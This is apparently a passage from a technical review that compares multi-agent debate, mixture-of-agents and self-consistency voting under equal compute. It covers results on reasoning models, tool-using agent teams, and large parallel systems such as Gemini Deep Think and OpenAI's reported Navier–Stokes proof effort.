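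Messages can still pay for themselves if they raise the accuracy an agent would reach with unlimited room. Call that ceiling $p$, the rise $\Delta p$, and let $\phi(g)$ be the share of the ceiling that an agent reaches with $g$ tokens. If $g_0$ is the room an agent has without messages, debate can beat a vote only when

$$\Delta p\;\phi(g) > p\,[\phi(g_0) - \phi(g)]$$

Suppose the ceiling is 80% and reading the messages lowers the share from 0.95 to 0.90. To compensate, the messages have to raise the ceiling by more than 4.4 points. If reading them lowers the share to 0.70, the ceiling would have to rise by about 28.6 points, which is impossible because it cannot exceed 100%.

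Nguyen and colleagues compared debate and self-consistency at 980 combinations of model, task, window and group size. They used five open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, CommonsenseQA and two mathematics benchmarks. Self-consistency was at least as accurate as debate in 93% of the settings. In a paired test, self-consistency was significantly better in 57% of the settings and debate in 0.5%, with no detectable difference in the rest. They also measured the rise in the ceiling directly for four model-task pairs and found that it was small and sometimes negative.

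Self-consistency's lead over debate depended heavily on the size of the context window. For Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K, it led by 42 points with a window of 1,200 tokens and by less than one point at 6,000, with no detectable lead at larger windows up to 32,000. The largest gaps come from debates that had almost no room to reason, and they do not apply to models with long windows and short messages.

### Why the studies disagree

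| Study | What it held equal | Result for communication |
|---|---|---|
| Wunderlich and colleagues | Estimated running time, roughly | Debate +1.3 points, mixture-of-agents +2.7 against the vote |
| Ferreira and colleagues | Tokens written | Debate level with the vote or behind it |
| Sajjadi Mohammadabadi | All tokens | Debate −1.5 points, mixture-of-agents −7.2 against the vote |
| Tran and Kiela | Limit on thinking tokens | Teams level with one agent or behind it above 100 tokens |
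| Bertalanič and Fortuna | Number of agents and rounds | Debate −1.7 to −27.6 points against revising alone |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Context window of each agent | Debate level with the vote or behind it in 93% of settings |

How well a large scheme compares with a single chain can depend on how the study measures cost. The mixture-of-agents that reached 71.4% wrote 16 answers, and 11 of its calls each read five earlier answers. With the token counts from the earlier example, it takes about as much running time as 20 chains but uses about as many total tokens as 57. A developer who pays mostly for output tokens will find it far more attractive than one who pays the same for every token. The choice of measure matters less for the four-call version.

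Two of the studies tested Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, and their results differ mostly because of the baseline. Mixture-of-agents scored 51.2% in Wunderlich and colleagues' test and 50.8% in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's. But a vote over 16 samples scored 58.1% in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test, while no method, including self-consistency, passed 53% in Wunderlich and colleagues'. Wunderlich and colleagues ran a compressed version of the model and extracted answers differently, and the two tests used different questions. Any of these could have weakened Wunderlich and colleagues' vote. It is unclear whether the same thing happened with the 70B model.

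The models also differ in whether they can use a larger budget to reason for longer. Llama 3.1, from 2024, was not trained to reason at length. Wunderlich and colleagues extended a single line of reasoning only by having the model criticise and revise its own answer, and this scored below a single chain. The reasoning models in Tran and Kiela's study could use a larger limit, at least up to a point, which made their single agent a stronger baseline. Results for one kind of model are therefore weak evidence about the other.

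Finally, whether communication can help depends on the task. In most of these tests every agent saw the same question, so messages could add reasoning but no new facts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also built a task in which each of five agents saw the clues that pointed to a wrong answer but only some of those that pointed to the right one. Debate solved 18.2% of these puzzles, and a vote over 30 answers, using nearly the same number of tokens, solved 1.0%. Debate clearly beat voting but did worse than guessing among the four options, which would have scored 25%. A single agent that saw all the clues scored 92.5% with 777 tokens. When one agent can hold all the evidence, a multi-agent scheme should be compared with a single agent that has all of it.

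## How the gain changes as models get stronger

Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency in 2022 and found that voting over 40 reasoning paths removed 3% of their weakest model's errors on GSM8K and 45% of their strongest model's. If that trend continued, aggregation would let stronger models use more of their ability than weaker ones. This is hard to test on recent models because a single chain now makes few errors on the usual benchmarks.

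### Fifteen paths from Gemini 2.5 Pro

Loo (2025), in *Reevaluating Self-Consistency Scaling in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. The model answered 98% of the questions correctly with one reasoning chain, 99.2% with three chains combined and 99.6% with 15. Combining 15 chains added only 1.6 points, but it removed four fifths of the single chain's errors, a larger share than for any of Wang and colleagues' models on GSM8K.

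That share is based on very few questions. The gain is eight correct answers if Pro was tested on 500 questions, but only four if it was tested on 250, the number Loo used for a smaller Gemini model. If extra paths were as likely to spoil an answer as to correct one, four changes would all go the same way one time in eight, and eight changes one time in 128.

The method replaced a plain vote with a separate model that read all the paths and chose the response that agreed best with the others. Another model graded the result. With 20 paths, the smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gained 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 0.4 on HotpotQA, but its accuracy went up and down as paths were added.

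Loo concludes that the larger model gains more steadily and that large samples waste computation, and both points fit the data. Each additional correct answer takes about 167 extra paths when going from one path to three, and about 3,000 when going from three to 15. Loo also warns that the benchmarks may be too easy for these models to reveal real differences.

### Four frontier models in January 2026

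Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, ran ordinary plurality votes on 100 GSM8K questions with four models that were at or near the frontier at the time:

| Model | One path (%) | Vote over 5 (%) | Vote over 20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 90 | 86 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78 | 74.3 | 74.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81 | 86 | 83 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98 | 99 | 98 |

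Of the eight changes in accuracy tested, only GPT-5.2's gain with five paths was statistically significant (p = 0.031). The chance that at least one of eight tests would give a p-value this low by luck is about one in five.

Claude Opus 4.5 got worse with self-consistency, but the drop could easily be noise (p = 0.581). A score of 74.3% is impossible on 100 questions, so some questions are probably missing from the count. Mehta suggests that the model overthinks and abandons correct first impressions. Self-consistency can't cause that, because each path answers the same prompt without seeing the others, and sampling 20 paths doesn't make any of them longer.

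A second measurement in the study suggests a fault in the data. Mehta also asked each model for its answer without any reasoning and recorded how often a path's final answer differed from it. The number of paths sampled should not affect this share. For Claude, it was 27% with one path, 89% with five and 66% with 20, far more variation than chance allows. Something other than the number of paths must have changed between the runs, so the study is weak evidence that voting harms this model.

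The low starting scores are another reason for caution. Single chains from GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, scored 89.2% on GSM8K in the tests by Haji and colleagues, but GPT-5.2 scored 78% in Mehta's. Mehta limited each response to 1,024 tokens, and when the software found no clearly marked answer, it took the last number in the text. A solution cut off at the limit could therefore be marked wrong, and part of GPT-5.2's 12-point gain may have come from outvoting such solutions.

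### Switching reasoning on and off in the same model

Models of different strength usually differ in size, training data and much else. Althoubi held these fixed within each model by switching the reasoning phase of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on and off, so any difference between the two modes must come from the reasoning.

The first comparison concerned the wrong answers. To measure how often they agree, Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong paths on the same question give the same answer:

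$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of wrong paths and $n_a$ is the number that give the wrong answer $a$. In the tank example, the first model's six wrong paths split three, two and one, so $C$ = 8/30, or 27%. The second model's seven split five, one and one, so $C$ = 20/42, or 48%.

The second comparison concerned the questions on which at most three of eight paths were right, since these are the ones a vote is likely to lose. The results for Qwen3-32B were:

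| Benchmark | Wrong answers match, reasoning on (%) | Wrong answers match, reasoning off (%) | Mostly wrong questions, reasoning on (%) | Mostly wrong questions, reasoning off (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 48.7 | 29.7 | 3.0 | 11.8 |
| AIME | 19.3 | 9.6 | 13.9 | 78.7 |
| AMC | 59.4 | 16.3 | 4.8 | 31.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 74.4 | 60.9 | 27.3 | 38.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 77.1 | 59.0 | 11.4 | 18.6 |

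Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning than without it in all ten combinations of model size and benchmark. The two modes make mistakes on different questions, which could distort the comparison, so Althoubi repeated it on questions where both modes had at least two wrong paths. The result held in all nine combinations with enough questions. The tenth, AMC with the 32B model, has the largest gap in the table, but only seven of its questions qualified.

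Reasoning also reduced the number of questions on which voting fails. Averaged over both model sizes and all five benchmarks, the share of questions with mostly wrong answers fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. Reasoning models therefore make fewer errors, though the errors they do make are harder to outvote.

Althoubi found some direct evidence of the first effect. On questions where a minority of the paths were right, the vote returned the correct answer 9.8% of the time for four reasoning models and 14.4% for four others. The difference was not statistically significant, partly because the reasoning models had few such questions. Where most paths were right, the vote gave a wrong answer on at most 0.2% of questions.

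These results also extend Bahuguna's study of voting on GPQA Diamond, which has no usable data from reasoning models. In Althoubi's experiment, Qwen3-8B got 47.0% of GPQA questions wrong in most of its attempts with reasoning off, and still did so on 33.9% with reasoning on.

### Share of headroom on easy and hard benchmarks

On MATH-500, a vote over eight paths raised accuracy by an average of 1.1 points for the four reasoning models and 3.5 points for the four other models, which had about three times as many errors left to correct. As a share of the gap between each model's original accuracy and 100%, the average gains were nearly equal, at 25.0% for the reasoning models and 24.9% for the others.

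Those averages compare different models. Within the Qwen3 pairs, the share was 31% with reasoning and 32% without it for the 8B model, and 29% with reasoning and 30% without it for the 32B model. Across all eight models, the share ranged from 17% to 32%. Olmo-3-Think-32B, which had the most accurate single chains, had the smallest share, but its gain was only three questions. So the trend from 2022 has stopped on this benchmark.

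Qwen3-32B with reasoning went from 21 errors to 15 on MATH-500, a gain of six questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained a similar number, eight, if it answered all 500 questions. Loo's figure of 80% for Gemini is a much larger share of the errors because Gemini started with only ten.

The claim has more support on the harder benchmarks. On the other four together, voting captured 16.3% of the headroom for reasoning models and 9.1% for the rest. Reasoning models gained 9.2 points on AIME and 5.3 on GPQA, compared with 4.7 and 3.5 for the others. They gained less on AMC and MMLU-Pro. AIME is the clearest case because the Qwen3 models without reasoning were mostly wrong on almost 80% of its questions. They seldom produced enough correct paths to win a vote, while the same models with reasoning often did. Althoubi also tried weighting the votes by confidence, but this did not correct the remaining errors.

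Agreement among paths was a slightly weaker sign of correctness with reasoning on. Outside MATH-500, a correct answer from Qwen3-8B had more support than a wrong one about 87% of the time without reasoning and 81% with it. The 32B model showed a similar drop, from 89% to 83%. The pattern did not hold across all eight models, but a developer who sets an abstention threshold in one mode should retest it in the other.

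### Better chains compared with more votes

A developer with a larger budget can buy more paths or better ones. Althoubi's token counts allow a direct comparison on MATH-500. The eight-path counts below are eight times the average for one path:

| Model and mode | Paths | Tokens written per question | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 1 | 1,200 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 8 | 9,600 | 89.4 |
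| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 1 | 5,251 | 94.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 8 | 42,008 | 96.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 1 | 878 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 8 | 7,024 | 89.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 1 | 4,376 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 8 | 35,008 | 97.0 |

One chain with reasoning was five to six points more accurate than a vote over eight chains without it, and used 55% to 62% as many tokens. Voting over eight reasoning chains instead of one added another 1.2 to 1.6 points, but used roughly 31,000 to 37,000 more tokens per question.

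Ma and Zhang ranked three reasoning models by voting accuracy, with DeepSeek-R1-8B lowest, gpt-oss-20b second and Qwen3-30B highest. When eight paths from either stronger model could overturn DeepSeek-R1-8B's 16-path vote, accuracy improved at some thresholds. But a plain vote over the stronger model's eight paths alone was more accurate than the combination at every threshold.

When gpt-oss-20b supplied the first vote and Qwen3-30B the replacements, the combination was not clearly better than eight paths from Qwen3-30B alone. Replacements from the weaker DeepSeek-R1-8B lowered the accuracy of both stronger models when five or six agreeing paths were enough to change the answer. If using the stronger model is practical, it makes sense to sample from it first.

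### Teams that use tools

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) studied a different kind of task, in which agents had to act step by step with tools, for example to search websites or repair software. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team design, giving teams and single agents the same total reasoning budget.

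The agents in their "independent" teams work separately, as in self-consistency, but the system joins their outputs together without comparing them or taking a vote. The poor results of these teams are therefore no evidence about voting. In a "centralised" team, a lead agent assigns work to the others and checks it. In a "decentralised" team, the agents debate until they reach a consensus, and a "hybrid" team combines the two designs.

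Here are average success rates, from the lowest single-agent score to the highest:

| Benchmark | One agent (%) | Independent team (%) | Centralised team (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus, web research | 32 | 21 | 32 |
| Terminal-Bench, command-line work | 34 | 35 | 28 |
| Finance Agent, financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software bugs | 52 | 44 | 51 |
| PlanCraft, planning in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 |
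| Workbench, office tasks | 63 | 56 | 62 |

The reported range of +80.8% to −70.0% is relative to the single agent. In points, the centralised team gained 28 on Finance Agent and the independent team lost 40 on PlanCraft. Much of this contrast comes from the difference between the tasks. On Finance Agent, agents can research company filings, news and operations at the same time. A PlanCraft task takes a few steps in a fixed order, so a team that splits it into research, inventory and crafting uses its budget on unnecessary messages.

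Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents starts to do harm once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The threshold comes from a formula that they fitted to all 260 results. If $P$ is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average, the estimated effect of adding agents is proportional to

$$0.040 - 0.236\,P$$

which is zero at $P \approx 0.17$. This point is uncertain. The 95% interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which alone would put the threshold anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. There is also an exception among the benchmarks, since decentralised teams beat the single agent on Workbench by 66.4% to 62.9%, although it had the highest starting score.

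The statistical support for the threshold is weaker still because the 260 results come from only six benchmarks. When the researchers accounted for this, they downgraded the −0.236 term from a confirmed effect to a "directional pattern". They cite the separate effect of single-agent success as confirmation of the ceiling, but that effect is positive and means only that teams tend to do better on tasks where single agents also do better.

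The formula explained only 37% of the variation in held-out scores, and a simpler version with just the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36%. The full formula was better at ranking designs than at predicting their scores, and picked the best design in 87% of held-out cases. Two of the benchmarks had only 20 tasks per configuration, so individual scores there are uncertain by about 20 points either way.

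In a smaller experiment that varied the number of agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. For the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, centralised teams gained little beyond five agents, and decentralised teams peaked with fewer agents than Flash's. For work of this kind, a stronger model may need a smaller team. The 45% threshold does not apply to plain voting, where all eight models Althoubi tested improved on MATH-500, although they started with scores between 84% and 96%.

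### Parallel reasoning in commercial models

Google's Deep Think product uses "parallel thinking and reinforcement learning" to test several hypotheses at once (*Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, 2025). Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for good results. The Decoder compares the approach to self-consistency and Tree of Thoughts, and reports that the added training teaches the model to use the extra paths productively. This is an important difference from most voting experiments, which sample from models without such training.

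The descriptions omit details a developer would need to copy the method, including the number of paths and the rule for combining them into one answer. That rule could be a vote, a trained scorer or another model call that writes a new solution. It is also unclear whether each path has access to the others' reasoning.

Google credits parallel reasoning for the results of Gemini 3 Deep Think, which scored 41.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, and 45.1% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* reports that the next version reached 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 in February 2026, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 68.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking setting. The 53.5-point gap between the new Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro Preview doesn't measure the gain from parallel paths alone, because the underlying model also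 changed.

A graph from Google DeepMind (2026) is more informative because it varies the computation for one system. On a set of PhD-level mathematics exercises graded by human experts, Deep Think's score rose early to about 30%, fluctuated, and ended at about 38% with the most computation. On exercises this hard, extra computation kept helping, though unevenly, well beyond the point where the gains from voting on MATH-500 level off. Aletheia, another Google DeepMind system, scored about 46% with less computation, so the way a system organises its attempts can matter more than their number.

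### Ten thousand agents and one proof

The largest case so far comes from mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time, which settled a question open for about 90 years. OpenAI released the proof in ordinary written form and in Lean, a proof assistant. Conover (2026), in *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, reports that thousands of agents worked on the question, and TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents took 88 hours.

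*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes further figures from OpenAI. The agents sent one another 2.7 million messages on this problem and wrote about 130 billion tokens, an average of 270 messages and about 13 million tokens for each of the 10,000 agents. Because the agents communicated, the arithmetic of independent votes does not apply.

As models get stronger, the gain from many attempts grows on problems they almost never solve and shrinks on problems they almost always solve. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a proof on each independent attempt, 10,000 attempts would include a correct proof 1% of the time. For a stronger model with a one-in-10,000 chance, the figure rises to 63%. A vote would be useless in both cases because nearly all attempts fail, but a proof checker can identify a single correct proof. On MATH-500, a single chain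 is already right 98% of the time, so extra attempts would add even less with a stronger model.

In OpenAI's timeline of the Navier–Stokes result, the agents reached their solution before GPT-6 Astra spent 17 hours translating it into Lean and verifying it. The system must therefore have had some way other than the checker to decide which ideas to pursue and which proof to translate. The passages that Willison quotes give message and token counts but don't include a rule for making those decisions.

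It is also hard to tell how much of the success came from the team and how much from the model. OpenAI said it started the project because of a "step change" in its internal model's performance and a rumour that someone had already solved two Millennium Prize problems. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians working on related problems, had used OpenAI's products in their research. OpenAI states that its researchers and agents did not see that work before its release, but it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the mathematicians' use of its products helped improve its models.

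The quoted figures include no comparison with a single agent given the same number of tokens. That comparison would be impractical at this scale, since one agent writing 100 tokens a second would take about 41 years to produce 130 billion.
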